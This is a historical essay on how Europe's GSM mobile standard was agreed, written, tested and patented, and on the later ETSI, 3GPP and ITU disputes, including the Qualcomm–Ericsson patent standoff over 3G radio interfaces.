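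The launch date was a harder problem. Early equipment is expensive and often faulty, so each operator has a reason to let the others go first. Suppose waiting a year costs an operator 15 in lost business but reduces the cost of its network from 60 to 40, because prices fall once the others have bought. If the other 13 start on time, the operator that waits earns 130 − 15 − 40 = 75 instead of 70. If all 14 wait, prices do not fall and each earns 130 − 15 − 60 = 55. The operators do better if all start on time than if all wait, but each does better still if it alone waits, so a promise without penalties is much weaker here.

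These figures are invented, but operators did have an incentive to wait. GSM phones cost about twice as much as analogue ones in 1991, and Nokia expected the gap to last until at least 1993 or 1994.

### From signatures to contracts

Manufacturers had to spend heavily before they could sell anything. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 July 1990* (1990) examined whether three of them, AEG, Alcatel and Nokia, could develop GSM network equipment together without breaking competition rules. The firms put the development cost at DM 300 to 500 million. They had only 15 potential customers, and the work would have little use elsewhere. If the consortium had won five of them, each contract would have had to cover DM 60 to 100 million in development costs alone.

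The three firms wanted the Commission to accept that none of them could manage alone, so they had an interest in a high estimate. But most of the rival bidders were also partnerships, and Motorola, which bid under its own name, relied on components from other firms. The Commission accepted the three firms' argument.

Marttinen (2007), in *GSM*, says that the memorandum assured manufacturers that their development costs were justified. The consortium's agreement suggests that this assurance was incomplete. The firms concluded the agreement on 21 December 1987, fifteen weeks after the operators had signed the memorandum, so they were clearly willing to commit money. But they evidently thought that a signatory might still back out, so they specified that the agreement would end automatically on 31 December 1992 if the French, German or any other important administration had not chosen GSM.

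Orders removed much of that doubt. Operators published invitations to tender on 5 January 1988, with tight deadlines. Denmark wanted a pilot system by the end of October, and Britain wanted a fully tested development system by June 1989. The committee and the operators' new organisation selected the parts of the specification that manufacturers needed to bid, about 3,000 pages, and completed them well enough for the operators to carry out the procurement between April and September. Every operator used the same documents, so a manufacturer could offer one basic design in several countries.

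In the autumn of 1988, operators signed ten contracts for network equipment, a step that Hillebrand and colleagues call the point of no return. The operators coordinated their purchases so that they bought compatible equipment at the same time, each under its own contract. An operator that withdrew now risked a claim from its supplier, a risk it had not faced under the memorandum alone.

### The missed launch date

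The opening was set for 1 July 1991. Karlsson and Lugn write in *Run-up to the GSM premiere* that only two operators were ready. That afternoon Harri Holkeri, a former Finnish prime minister, made the first official GSM call on the network of Radiolinja, a new private Finnish operator. He reached the city manager of Tampere, but a call to Turku failed.

Customers had hardly any phones to buy. ETSI had approved the first version of the standard only in May 1991, and the equipment for testing phones against it was late. Manufacturers were also reluctant to produce phones in volume while approval in one country did not guarantee approval in another. Vodafone switched on its network in December 1991 despite the shortage. Manninen dates the real commercial start to June 1992, when phones with interim approval became available.

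By the end of 1992, 12 networks were operating commercially in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Portugal and Sweden. Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones* counts 13 networks in seven areas, perhaps because it includes a limited service. On either count, only about half of the 13 original signatory countries had a network 18 months after the promised date. Operators in only seven countries had signed any roaming agreements by the end of October 1992.

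The shortage of phones explains only part of the delay, because many operators also had little need for a new network. Among the countries that had or planned an analogue network at 900 MHz, only Britain and Switzerland expected to run short of capacity by 1992. The others expected to have enough until at least 1995, and five expected to postpone GSM until 1997 or later. Italy, Spain and Austria opened new analogue networks as late as 1990 and were unlikely to write them off a year later. Britain extended its analogue system, and Vodafone held back a full commercial GSM service until the summer of 1993. Much as the timing game predicts, these operators accepted the common standard but had good reasons to let others start first.

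### How much the memorandum explains

Christopher Gent, who signed the memorandum and later headed Vodafone, calls GSM "the single most important agreement in the history of telecommunications". Temple, who had more reason than anyone to exaggerate, calls the memorandum pivotal but one factor among several.

New operators also provided momentum. Germany had 90% of Europe's GSM customers in 1992 and 73% in 1993, and much of the momentum there came from Mannesmann, an industrial group that had won a licence to compete with the state operator. Mannesmann had not signed the memorandum in 1987. It had no analogue network to fall back on, and Temple credits it with driving the supply of phones because it "had no other choice". Radiolinja, which was not an original signatory either, took an even greater risk by ordering its network from Nokia in 1989, before Radiolinja had a licence or Nokia had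 a system ready.

Unused frequencies also helped in Germany, where the existing network was short of capacity and the 900 MHz band was free of analogue phones. But they cannot explain the early launches in the Nordic countries. In February 1991 Nokia expected GSM to struggle there and in Britain because analogue networks worked well and phones were cheap. It was right about Britain, but seven of the twelve commercial networks that opened in 1992 were in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. In all three countries, as in Germany, private operators were competing with the state operator, and most of the private operators had no analogue business to protect.

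The Directive does not explain this pattern either. Finland and Sweden, which were not subject to it, opened networks in 1992, while only four of the twelve Community members had a full commercial service that year. *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks* (Bach 2000) gives more credit to the European Commission, describing its initiatives as "pivotal supranational leadership". A large common market did give manufacturers economies of scale, as Bach says, but the order in which countries launched seems to have depended more on whom their governments had licensed.

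Forecasts from 1988 greatly underestimated demand for GSM. They put the number of users in 15 European countries at 15.4 million in 2000, but the actual figure was 237 million. For Portugal the forecast was 8,000, and the country had 6.7 million. Such demand would probably have made almost any workable digital system a success, but it does not explain why Europe had only one.

The memorandum mattered most between September 1987 and the autumn of 1988, before Mannesmann or Radiolinja had a licence. It brought established operators to the market together, and manufacturers began to pay for development. The four Bonn countries might have achieved this by themselves, since they were forecast in 1988 to have 71% of future users. But Bonn was a declaration by governments, and in Britain private operators had to place the orders. Mannesmann could later choose among about ten bids for its network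 because manufacturers had already started work on GSM.

A second memorandum achieved less because the demand was missing. In January 1990 European operators signed one for ERMES, a common standard for pagers, which are small receivers for short messages. The Community again supported the project with directives. Limited operation was due to begin in January 1993, but the first network, in France, did not open until October 1994. By October 1995 the memorandum had 37 signatories from 22 countries, but only France and Hungary had networks.

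Paging itself was still growing, and Britain had twice as many pager users in 1996 as in 1988. ERMES failed because existing paging systems were cheaper and GSM phones could soon send text messages as well as receive them. In the assurance game, this means each additional adopter was worth too little. If another operator's network is worth 4 instead of 10, then 13 of them are worth only 52, less than the cost of 60. An operator would then lose money even if everyone else joined, so signing together would not prevent the loss.

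## How the GSM specification was written, tested and revised

CEPT's GSM committee wrote the 3,000 or so pages behind the first ten GSM equipment contracts, which operators signed in the autumn of 1988. ETSI, which usually gets the credit for the GSM standard, was only a few months old at the time. It took over the committee in the spring of 1989 and hardly changed the committee's working methods.

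Drafting had begun in earnest in 1986. Manninen describes an action plan from February of that year that listed the documents the standard would need, called Recommendations, and assigned each to a working party. A permanent staff of a coordinator, six experts and a couple of secretaries started work in June. In February 1986 the list had 72 Recommendations, 14 of them in first draft. By March 1988 there were 70 first drafts, but the list had grown to 146, so the number of Recommendations without a draft had risen from 58 to 76.

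The tenders forced the committee to decide which Recommendations were urgent. Bidders needed 61 of them by spring 1988. In the first week of March, 34 were final, 16 were late and the committee had postponed the other 11. It held an extra meeting at the end of the month and then sent 73 Recommendations to 92 companies.

Manufacturers helped to write these documents. From spring 1987 their engineers could join the working parties as part of an operator's delegation, and at ETSI the firms became members themselves. Ericsson's company history attributes the move to ETSI to a shift of power, after which an organisation of telephone administrations no longer seemed the right place to settle principles. ETSI published the finished standard and wrote its later versions, but CEPT designed the system and wrote most of the first version.

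### Freezing the first version

Around 1988, the committee realized it could not specify every planned service in time for the promised opening in 1991. A working party had already ranked the services in early 1986. Every network would have to offer the essential ones, operators could choose whether to offer additional ones, and the rest needed more study. The committee now split the standard into Phase 1, which would contain what operators needed to open, and Phase 2, which would follow. Hillebrand and colleagues date this approach to 1990, probably because the action plan did not reflect it until June of that year.

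Phase 1 covered telephony, international roaming, call forwarding and call barring, which lets a customer block certain kinds of call. It also included the whole radio system, the core network, the security design and the SIM card. Text messaging was postponed to Phase 2. France and Germany had proposed it years earlier and a subgroup had drafted specifications, but operators cared more about telephony.

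The committee also made the text harder to change. From the autumn of 1988, anyone who wanted to alter a Recommendation had to submit a formal change request. In early 1989 the committee sorted these requests into four classes, and only the most urgent class had to be settled as soon as possible. In January 1990 it froze Phase 1, at about 5,000 pages, which meant it could still correct errors and fill gaps but could not add features. Manufacturers could then design equipment without worrying that the committee would add more requirements at its next meeting.

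Formal approval took much longer. In the spring of 1990 the committee sent 32 Recommendations to ETSI's public enquiry and did not expect them back until December. ETSI's Technical Assembly was to vote on them in April 1991, 15 months after the freeze. A manufacturer that waited for the vote would have had at most three months to prepare for the launch, so in practice the freeze mattered more than the approval.

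Some operators bought validation systems, which let them try out the specification before they opened a network. Hillebrand and colleagues consider these operators' feedback important for the specification's quality. Other faults appeared only in live networks. For example, some operators had trouble when they switched on frequency hopping, although every phone was supposed to support it from the start.

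### Changing a standard already in use

In 1990 the committee decided it could not recall phones approved for Phase 1 and would reject any change that stopped them working. A Phase 1 phone had to receive Phase 1 services on a Phase 2 network, and a Phase 2 phone had to receive at least those services on a Phase 1 network. A customer with a new phone could travel to a country with an old network and still make calls, but might lose call waiting. Operators upgraded their networks fairly quickly, partly because manufacturers did not want to maintain two versions of the software.

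Phase 2 added call waiting, conference calls, display of the caller's number and better data services. It also added a speech coder that halved the capacity each call needed, so a radio channel could carry 16 calls instead of eight. In the autumn of 1990 the committee planned to finish Phase 2 by December 1991, but it froze the full package in October 1995, nearly four years late.

Some of the work in Phase 2 repaired earlier shortcuts. Britain had asked for an 1800 MHz version of GSM for a new group of operators and set a short deadline. The committee met the deadline by modifying the 900 MHz specifications where necessary, but the two sets of documents then diverged in ways that had no technical purpose. Phase 2 merged them, which later allowed manufacturers to make phones that worked in both bands, so customers of the 1800 MHz networks could use the many 900 MHz networks abroad.

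Most participants expected Phase 2 to complete GSM. To have a chance of finishing it, the committee stopped accepting new items in 1992, and rejected requests began to build up, including one for a larger alphabet for text messages, which Arab countries and China needed. In March 1993 Nokia submitted a single page arguing that GSM would have to compete with improved rivals well into the next decade, and that the existing compatibility rules left no room for a third phase. The paper caused a row. The committee's chairman, Philippe Dupuis, called an open workshop in Helsinki that October, where many operators and manufacturers that had invested heavily in GSM wanted it to keep developing for as long as possible. The committee agreed to treat Phase 2 as a platform and to keep adding to it, under the name Phase 2+.

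The additions came in yearly releases. The committee chose the features for each release and worked out what each one would change in the phone, the SIM card, the radio system, the network and the tests. Each change request had to address compatibility between releases. The committee then reissued all the specifications in full, so engineers did not have to assemble the current standard from an old text and its supplements.

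| Version | Frozen or completed | Examples of what it added |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | January 1990 | Telephony, roaming, call forwarding |
| Phase 2 | October 1995 | Call waiting, conference calls, half-rate speech coder |
| Release 96 | February 1997 | Better speech coder, applications on the SIM card |
| Release 97 | End of 1997 | First stage of packet data (GPRS) |
| Release 98 | End of 1998 | Keeping a phone number when changing operator |
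| Release 99 | March 2000 | Faster data (EDGE), first 3G specifications |

GPRS is a good example of how much a release could change. Before it, a phone had to set up a call to send data and occupied a channel for the whole call. GPRS let several users share a channel, each sending packets only when they had data to send, and let operators charge by volume. This required substantial changes to the radio system and two new kinds of node in the core network. But GPRS kept the old time slots, and the new nodes formed a separate network alongside the existing one, so people with old phones could still make calls.

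Keeping a single text became harder once other continents adopted GSM. An American committee maintained its own version for the 1900 MHz band, and small, unintended incompatibilities arose, much as they had at 1800 MHz. In 1997 the two committees agreed to merge their texts and to approve every new item twice. Friedhelm Hillebrand, who chaired the ETSI committee from 1996, calls the procedure cumbersome. Chinese operators planned networks with more nodes than the core network protocol could address, and were urging their suppliers to write a Chinese version, which might soon have become incompatible with the one used in the rest of the world. The ETSI committee's chairman proposed that the operators bring their requirements to ETSI instead, and they took part there as observers and later as associate members.

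### One machine to test every phone

Before a GSM phone could go on sale, a national authority had to approve the model. A laboratory connected a sample to a system simulator, a machine that imitates a network, and ran a published series of tests to see whether the phone responded correctly. The Nordic countries had tested phones for their analogue network in a similar way.

The operators' memorandum group specified a GSM simulator and coordinated its purchase, so that several operators would use the same machine as the only tool for type approval. If each country had used a different simulator, the same phone might have passed in one country and failed in another. The compatibility standard therefore depended on a measurement standard, which consisted of one set of tests and one instrument.

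However, a delay to the test simulator held up every phone. In July 1992, a year after the official launch, Britain notified its trading partners of a temporary approval test for phones on its 1800 MHz networks. The notice, GATT's *TBT/Notif.92.167* (1992), explains that no suitable simulator was available for the full test and none could be ready in time. It says the same was true of ordinary GSM phones. The memorandum group and TRAC, a committee of European regulators, had therefore adopted a shorter interim test in April 1992.

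Operators were desperate for phones by then. In Ericsson's *God send mobiles*, an engineer remembers only two models that worked in Germany at the launch, and speech on both broke up after about a minute. Georg Schmitt, the head of Mannesmann, ordered 30,000 phones from Ericsson for delivery before the end of 1992, and said he had finally understood that GSM stood for "God Send Mobiles!" Ericsson's first handheld phones arrived that autumn, three weeks late, and Nokia launched its own in November.

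CEPT's *Type Approval Procedures and Free Circulation for GSM Mobile Stations* (1993) sets out the interim scheme. Laboratories tested speech only, on an interim simulator. They did not have to try the phone on a real network, because the approval was meant to count in every country. The manufacturer had to declare that it had designed the phone to meet the full specification, NET 10, and had to apply for the full test at the same time. It also promised in writing to modify or replace any phone that later failed that test. An authority could withdraw an approval immediately if the phone showed significant errors, and no interim approval could last beyond 1 January 1994.

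This was a sensible way to deal with the instrument's delay. Customers got phones sooner, and the manufacturer, which knew most about the phone's weaknesses, carried much of the risk. A firm that had sold 30,000 phones would have to fix all of them if the model failed. The scheme gave less protection against faults that the full test did not cover, since the promise applied only to phones that failed it.

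Once one national body had approved a phone model, manufacturers could sell it and travellers could use it in every European country with a GSM network. A manufacturer selling three models in 15 countries therefore needed three approvals instead of 45. Regulators also agreed not to require a licence for each phone. Approved phones carried the mark "CEPT GSM" and a 15-digit number whose first six digits identified the approved type. Officials could check the mark on the case, and operators could check the type by requesting the number from the phone by radio.

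CEPT's scheme was an interim measure until European Community law applied. Directive 91/263/EEC provided for mutual recognition of approvals and let the Commission turn technical requirements into law through a common regulation for all member states. In a further notice circulated by GATT (1992), the Community presented the memorandum group's 166-page test specification, written for a voluntary agreement among operators, as the basis for that regulation.

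ETSI wrote the later requirements. The Slovenian standards body SIST (2000) adopted one set, TBR 19, which covers access to GSM networks. ETSI's *TBR 31* (1997) covers Phase 2 phones for the 1800 MHz band, including those that also work at 900 MHz. Every new phase needed new tests, and Hillebrand and colleagues count writing them among the big tasks of Phase 2.

### Patents and the firms without any

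The committee had demanded free licences for radio designs and speech coders, but only for users in CEPT countries. Everyone else was to pay commercial rates. A promise of free licences also binds only the firms that make it, and the committee recognised in 1986 that it might be unable to do anything about patents held outside Europe.

At a meeting of engineers and patent experts in London in December 1986, some participants were not sure that free licences were a good idea. They suggested that European firms might need some protection from foreign competitors before they would invest. Trade agreements ruled out using type approval to provide that protection, but patents might work.

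In 1987 Britain proposed a patent club for operators that had signed the memorandum and manufacturers on their lists of approved bidders. Members would get licences on fair and reasonable terms, outsiders would pay commercial rates, and only members could supply equipment. If an outsider claimed infringement, the members would fight the claim together. The committee broadly approved the plan that autumn, but the club was never formed. Manninen thinks the plan favoured operators over manufacturers and that opposition from the American firm Motorola probably ended it.

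According to the usual account, Motorola rejected the committee's patent policy in 1988. Manninen found no sign of this in the committee's papers, which are incomplete, and suspects Motorola was really objecting to the operators' joint purchasing and to open-ended promises about patents. One paper from 1988 discusses purchase terms that would have moved all the risk of patent claims from operators to manufacturers. Temple says the memorandum was meant to equalise patent terms between firms in the Franco-German programme and other firms, but "did not entirely succeed".

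Motorola had good commercial reasons to resist. *The evolution of intellectual property strategy in innovation ecosystems* (Holgersson, Granstrand and Bogers, 2018) describes a gentlemen's agreement among European firms to be generous to one another with patents. Hardly anyone had patented the Nordic analogue system, and the Europeans took out relatively few patents on GSM, but Motorola patented heavily. It was a foreign supplier in markets that favoured domestic ones, and it had no digital exchanges to sell alongside its radio equipment, so licences were an important way to earn back its research costs.

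The large suppliers settled the matter by licensing their patents to each other. In April 1993 Motorola (1993) announced an agreement with Nokia that covered all their existing and future essential patents, which are those that any equipment built to the standard must use. Motorola said it now had cross-licences with all the leading makers of GSM equipment, and presented them as proof of its commitment to open systems. Operators benefited because they could combine Motorola's base stations with another firm's exchanges.

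Firms with no patents to exchange had to pay for licences. Holgersson and colleagues cite an estimate that royalties came to 29% of the cost of a handset for a new entrant. Motorola at first collected large royalties from established suppliers too, but they had patents to bargain with, and their position could improve as the standard changed. Ericsson eventually reduced its payments because Motorola needed updates to GSM, presumably ones on which Ericsson held patents.

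The committee had tried to prevent any one patent owner from blocking the standard, but the finished standard still contained many essential patents (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2000, *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure*). By June 2007 about 45 firms had reported 561 patent families as essential, each family covering one invention in several countries. Independent reviewers judged only 158 of them, or 28%, to be essential. Nokia held 67 of the 158, Ericsson 31, Motorola 19, Siemens nine and British Telecom five, together 83%.

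Those figures include many later additions to GSM, so they do not show who held which patents in 1992, but they do show how thoroughly Nokia and Ericsson had given up their old habits. A former Ericsson chief executive described Motorola's behaviour as a shock that led Ericsson to start managing its patents strategically.

ETSI inherited the patent problem and first tried to solve it by compulsion. Under rules approved in 1993, members had to sign an undertaking to license any patent essential to a standard, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A firm could withhold a patent only if it gave notice within 180 days of the formal approval of a new piece of work. If a firm refused to sign, ETSI would expel it or reduce it to an observer.

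Tech Monitor reported that IBM flatly refused. IBM argued that 180 days into a project it could not tell which of its patents would turn out to be essential. It also objected that the rules put the burden on the patent owner, when users are normally responsible for avoiding infringement. An American trade association to which IBM belonged complained to the European Commission. ETSI's deputy director, Frede Ask, replied that working groups should not spend years on a standard only to redesign it at the last minute around a withheld patent. IBM said that no other standards body it belonged to had ever had this problem, and Ask compared the rules to insuring a house against fire. GSM's experience only partly supports Ask. Patents had caused trouble, but the main owners did license them, and the lasting problem was their price.

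ETSI gave way and replaced the undertaking with an interim policy, which its *ETR 314* (1996) dates to 23 November 1994. When an essential patent comes to light, ETSI asks the owner to promise, within three months, irrevocable licences on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" terms. The owner may require licensees to offer the same in return. The policy sets no limit on royalties, so it would not by itself have removed the 29% barrier. By the time it came, more than a year and a half after Motorola's agreement with Nokia, the leading suppliers had already exchanged licences.

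Lawyers still disagree about what the promise means. Pocknell and Djavaherian, who both work on licensing disputes, argue in *The History of the ETSI IPR Policy* from documents of the period that its drafters intended licences for anyone who asked, and expected the royalty on each unit to fall as the standard enlarged the market. Companies that earn money from patents prefer a looser reading, which the brief wording allows. The loose wording let engineers finish later standards without first agreeing on prices, but it left courts to decide what the promise means. Pocknell and Djavaherian cite an estimate that ETSI's policy accounts for about three quarters of all litigation over essential patents.

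## How 3G ended with several radio interfaces

While ETSI was still extending GSM, the ITU was planning a worldwide successor. Hjelm's *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication* traces the plan to a group set up in 1985. The system, which the ITU later named IMT-2000, was meant to let customers carry one small phone to any country and use it for fast data as well as calls.

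GSM started with a band that every European country could clear, but IMT-2000 did not have that advantage. In 1992 a world radio conference identified 230 MHz around 2 GHz for it but did not require governments to keep those frequencies free. Some of them were auctioned for other mobile services in the Americas, which made 3G harder to introduce there, according to ITU's *The dawn of 3G mobile systems*. Many operators there would therefore need a 3G system that could share a band with their existing networks.

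### A family instead of one system

By the mid-1990s, firms that had invested in GSM worried that IMT-2000 would make it obsolete. In May 1995 the European Union, the United States and Japan discussed this and recommended that every second-generation system should have a path to the third, and that regional standards bodies should write the detailed specifications.

Hillebrand, the new chairman of ETSI's mobile committee, concluded that the ITU could not get the world to agree on one new system. As Hillebrand and colleagues explain, industrial interests differed too much, and the ITU had never produced such a complex standard. He drafted a paper proposing an "IMT2000 Family of Systems". Under this proposal, the ITU would coordinate spectrum, set minimum requirements and recognise the systems that met them, and each regional body would specify its own system. ETSI's committee approved the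 paper in February 1997 after a lively discussion, and the ITU accepted the concept that December.

Hillebrand is describing his own success here, but Ericsson's *A stroke of genius* also credits him with the word "family". One participant quoted there admired the idea because it meant the ITU did not have to decide on detailed specifications. But the idea was not entirely new to the ITU. In April 1997, its *Request for Submission of Candidate Radio Transmission Technologies* had called for as few radio interfaces as possible but allowed more than one.

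The ITU continued to promote a single standard in public. A background paper for its 1998 conference argued that one standard would particularly help developing countries (ITU, 1998). *ITU Approves IMT-2000 Specification* (Keenan, 1999) says that the ITU gave up on a single standard only in 1999. This is compatible with the 1997 decision if that decision settled only that the family could have several members, and left open how many there would be and whether the most similar ones would merge.

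### Europe votes on its radio

ETSI needed a radio interface for its own member of the family. Choosing a radio for GSM had led to bitter confrontations, so the committee tried a more cooperative method. Any company could propose a design and contribute to all the others. By June 1997 the proposals had formed five groups. One was a relay method that would work with any of the others, which left four. In December the radio experts reported that all the designs met the requirements and that they could not agree on one.

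The full committee took an indicative vote in Madrid. W-CDMA, which separates callers by code on a wide channel, received 58.5%. TD-CDMA, which combines codes with time slots, received 41.5%, and nobody voted for the other two proposals. ETSI's rules required 71%, so neither proposal had enough support.

On 28 January 1998, 316 delegates met in Paris for a formal vote. Both camps had improved their designs, but W-CDMA won only 61.1% of the vote, short of the majority it needed, and TD-CDMA won 38.7%. Neither camp had new voters to bring in, so another vote would have changed little, and the deadlock could have blocked the whole programme.

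That evening the two camps agreed to combine their designs. W-CDMA would use paired bands, in which phones transmit on one frequency and receive on another (frequency division duplex, or FDD). TD-CDMA would use unpaired bands, in which the phone and the base station take turns on the same frequency (time division duplex, or TDD). The next morning every ETSI member present endorsed the compromise.

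The available spectrum made this easier. Hjelm lists 60 MHz in each direction for W-CDMA and 35 MHz for TD-CDMA, so the majority's design got 120 of 155 MHz, or 77%. According to RCR Wireless' *ETSI REACHES 3G CONSENSUS*, a report in the American trade press, delegates intended W-CDMA for wide areas and TD-CDMA mainly for indoor use by people who were hardly moving. The losers kept a place in the standard, and the winners gave up little. Strictly speaking, ETSI had put two radio interfaces under one name rather than choosing one.

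### Two partnerships to write the specifications

The vote for W-CDMA also brought Europe closer to Japan, where engineers had developed W-CDMA's core concept. Talks in the autumn of 1997 had suggested that Europe, Japan and the American GSM operators could share one system if ETSI chose W-CDMA. But the Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo then announced that it would develop GSM's core network further in a Japanese standards body. Hillebrand feared that the versions would diverge, as the American and Chinese versions of GSM had begun to do. ETSI could not simply admit the newcomers, because only European organisations could become full members.

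He proposed a partnership of standards bodies with equal rights. Some members of ETSI's board feared a serious loss of influence, and an extraordinary assembly had to decide the matter in September 1998. It agreed in principle to create 3GPP, but a proposal to include the core network fell short of the required 71%. About twenty people then negotiated a compromise. 3GPP would specify the complete 3G system, ETSI would keep the remaining work on second-generation GSM, and members who wanted a UMTS based on fixed networks would get their own project. That project drew 30 to 50 delegates, compared with 350 at 3GPP's first technical meeting in December 1998, and closed in 2000 without producing specifications.

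The American Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) set up a second partnership, 3GPP2, for the rival system cdma2000. Standards bodies from Japan, South Korea and China joined both partnerships.

### Two kinds of network to build on

Qualcomm, a Californian firm, had pioneered code division in mobile phones. Its second-generation system, IS-95, already had many customers in America and Asia, and cdma2000 extended it.

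The two 3G designs, W-CDMA and cdma2000, had much in common. Both sent each bit as a coded pattern of shorter pulses called chips. W-CDMA eventually sent 3.84 million chips per second, or about 315 for each bit on a 12.2 kilobit-per-second voice channel. cdma2000 sent 3.6864 million chips per second, only 4% fewer. That was exactly three times the rate of the older IS-95 system, which helped operators run cdma2000 alongside it.

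Base stations in cdma2000 had to be synchronized, as in IS-95, while those in W-CDMA could run independently and be identified by different codes. Hjelm attributes most of the differences between the two interfaces to compatibility with older systems.

Operators also wanted to keep their core networks, the exchanges and databases that route calls and keep track of customers. W-CDMA worked with GSM's core network, which used the GSM-MAP protocol, while cdma2000 worked with the American core network, which used IS-41, later renamed ANSI-41. In August 1998 Qualcomm (1998) cited a forecast that each protocol would serve more than 100 million customers by the end of the year. The IS-41 total included networks that did not use Qualcomm's radio system.

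Installed bases of this size change the payoffs in the game that Farrell and Simcoe describe. In the earlier example, a firm that gave up its own design still earned 10, against 4 without an agreement. Suppose instead that each side can earn 8 by upgrading its existing network, and that switching to the other side's design means writing off equipment worth 5. The side that gives way now earns 10 − 5 = 5, so it does better to refuse and earn 8. France and Germany had little installed base at 900 MHz, so they stood to lose much less by agreeing on GSM.

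### A test that every candidate could pass

The ITU invited proposals in April 1997 and set a common method for judging them. ITU's *Guidelines for Evaluation of Radio Transmission Technologies for IMT-2000* (1997), also called Recommendation M.1225, listed seven criteria:

- efficient use of spectrum
- complexity, and hence cost
- quality
- flexibility
- effects on the fixed network
- suitability for handheld phones
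- coverage, or for satellites the efficient use of power

Sponsors had to describe their designs on a standard form by 30 June 1998, and evaluation groups had to report by 30 September. Any interested organisation could set up a group, including a company that had submitted its own design. The groups worked mainly by analysis and simulation, using shared models of offices, streets and moving vehicles. They held no joint field trial like the one in Paris in 1986, though they could ask a sponsor for hardware tests.

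An ITU committee called Task Group 8/1 then checked the designs against minimum requirements. Each design had to carry 2,048 kilobits per second in an office, 384 for a pedestrian or 144 in a vehicle, with no more than one wrong bit in a million. Meeting the requirements in one of these settings was enough. A design that failed could still go forward if the task group saw some benefit in it and made a written case for it.

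M.1225 suggested grading each feature of a design as poor, fair, good or excellent, and weighting the features by importance. Evaluation groups could change the weights or add features to suit different countries' needs, so M.1225 did not produce a ranking that everyone had to accept. Suppose design A is one grade better than design B on one feature and two grades worse on another. If the first feature has a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1, A leads by 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1 point. If both have a weight of 1, A trails by 2 − 1 = 1 point.

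The ITU received ten proposals for ground networks and six for satellite networks. The ITU's *Key Characteristics for the International Mobile Telecommunications-2000 (IMT-2000) Radio Interfaces* (2000) records that all sixteen met the minimum requirements. M.1225 had expressly excluded choosing among the proposals, which the task group was to do by consensus, considering risk, patents and the upgrading of existing networks.

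The Paris tests had at least left France and Germany without a technical argument, but the ITU's procedure passed every sponsor's proposal. A stricter test might not have helped much. ITU standards are voluntary, so an operator with a large IS-95 network could have ignored a decision in favor of W-CDMA.

### Two companies with a veto

Under the ITU's patent policy, owners of essential patents could waive their rights, promise to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or refuse to do either. If an owner refused, the ITU could not adopt a standard that depended on the patent.

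In April 1998 Qualcomm warned ETSI that it would withhold patents it considered essential to W-CDMA unless the system became compatible with IS-95. In August it formally declined to license them under ETSI's patent policy, and in October it told the ITU the same. Qualcomm (1998) attached three "fairness principles" to any licence. The first was that the world should have one converged code-division standard, and the second was that this standard should work equally well with both core networks. The third was that where designs differed, the better one should be chosen, or the one "most compatible with existing technology" if neither was demonstrably better.

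This would have settled most ties in Qualcomm's favor despite sounding neutral, because the existing code-division technology was largely Qualcomm's. Qualcomm did have a reasonable complaint. Europe had not yet allowed any code-division system for mobile service, and Qualcomm said ETSI had shown little interest in cdma2000. Hjelm reports that Qualcomm also expected a converged standard to greatly increase its royalties, which made up only 4.1% of its sales in 1998 but were an important source of profit.

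Ericsson denied that W-CDMA infringed Qualcomm's patents. The two firms had been in court since 1995, and Ericsson claimed its own patents on IS-95 and cdma2000. It offered licences only to companies that offered theirs in return, and it too sent the ITU a refusal.

ITU's *Patent issues related to the radio transmission technologies for IMT-2000 radio interface* (1999) lists the proposals that each firm blocked. Qualcomm blocked five, including the European and Japanese versions of W-CDMA, and Ericsson blocked two, cdma2000 and a Korean proposal. Together they blocked seven of the ten designs for ground-based networks. The other three were China's TD-SCDMA and two time-division systems.

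The ITU's rule was meant to keep engineers from wasting time on a standard nobody could use, but it let a single refusal block a proposal. Twenty-two companies had told ETSI that they held patents essential to its proposal, and any of them could have blocked it at the ITU. Motorola had been able to make GSM more expensive, but it had not stopped the committee from finishing the specification. In the 3G dispute, each firm could stop the other's system, so both would lose if they held out.

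### Washington and Brussels

Qualcomm also took its case to the American government. In June 1998 a Qualcomm executive told a congressional committee that Europe's choice would force IS-95 operators to build entirely new networks. In September the Senate passed a resolution calling for a harmonised worldwide standard compatible with all existing systems. On 19 December four senior officials, including Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, wrote to the European Commission. European Voice (1999), a Brussels newspaper, called Qualcomm's campaign a "remarkable Washington lobbying exercise".

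The Americans complained that Europe was about to make W-CDMA compulsory before the ITU had decided. Martin Bangemann, the European commissioner for telecommunications, denied it. According to Hjelm, the planned European law on UMTS did not specify a technology or make UMTS the only permitted system.

That was formally true, but the Americans had a point about the likely effect. RCR Wireless' *QUALCOMM CLAIMS 3G IPRS IN ITU LETTER* reported in October 1998 that the European Parliament planned to vote on a bill requiring one ETSI-approved 3G standard. ETSI had endorsed only W-CDMA, so the bill would in effect have required W-CDMA without naming it.

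### An ultimatum, a compromise and a settlement

In December 1998 the ITU warned that it might consider only time-division systems unless Qualcomm and Ericsson resolved their dispute by the end of the year. Both firms repeated their refusals. RCR Wireless' *ITU WORKS AROUND IPR OBSTACLES* reported that an ITU official then said the blocked designs were out of the process for the time being. But he also wanted engineers to continue the technical work, which greatly weakened the threat.

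Most ITU members did not want it carried out. Operators had mostly stayed out of the dispute until then, but in January 1999 fourteen operators with networks in America, Asia and Europe wrote to the ITU to support its work and call for fair licences (ITU (1999) lists them). At a special meeting in Kuala Lumpur on 6 February, Qualcomm and an association of code-division firms wanted to suspend the work until the patent dispute was over, but they were in the minority, according to RCR Wireless' *ITU MEMBERS SAY OK TO 3G TECHNICAL WORK*.

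Later that month, the Transatlantic Business Dialogue, a forum for company heads and officials, backed a compromise in which several technologies would share the name IMT-2000 and operators would choose among them. According to Ericsson's history, this meant that nobody had to lose face.

Task Group 8/1 met in Fortaleza, Brazil, and approved the main characteristics of the radio interfaces on 19 March. ITU (1999) describes the result as "a single flexible standard, with a choice of multiple access methods". The blocked designs stayed in, with a note that patents might still obstruct them. Hjelm writes that this was the only option on which the meeting could reach consensus.

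Ericsson and Qualcomm announced their settlement six days later, on 25 March. They ended their lawsuits, licensed their patents to each other and promised fair licences to the rest of the industry. Ericsson bought the part of Qualcomm that made network equipment. Both firms would support one code-division standard with three optional modes, one based on W-CDMA, one based on cdma2000 and one using TDD. Each mode would work with both core networks.

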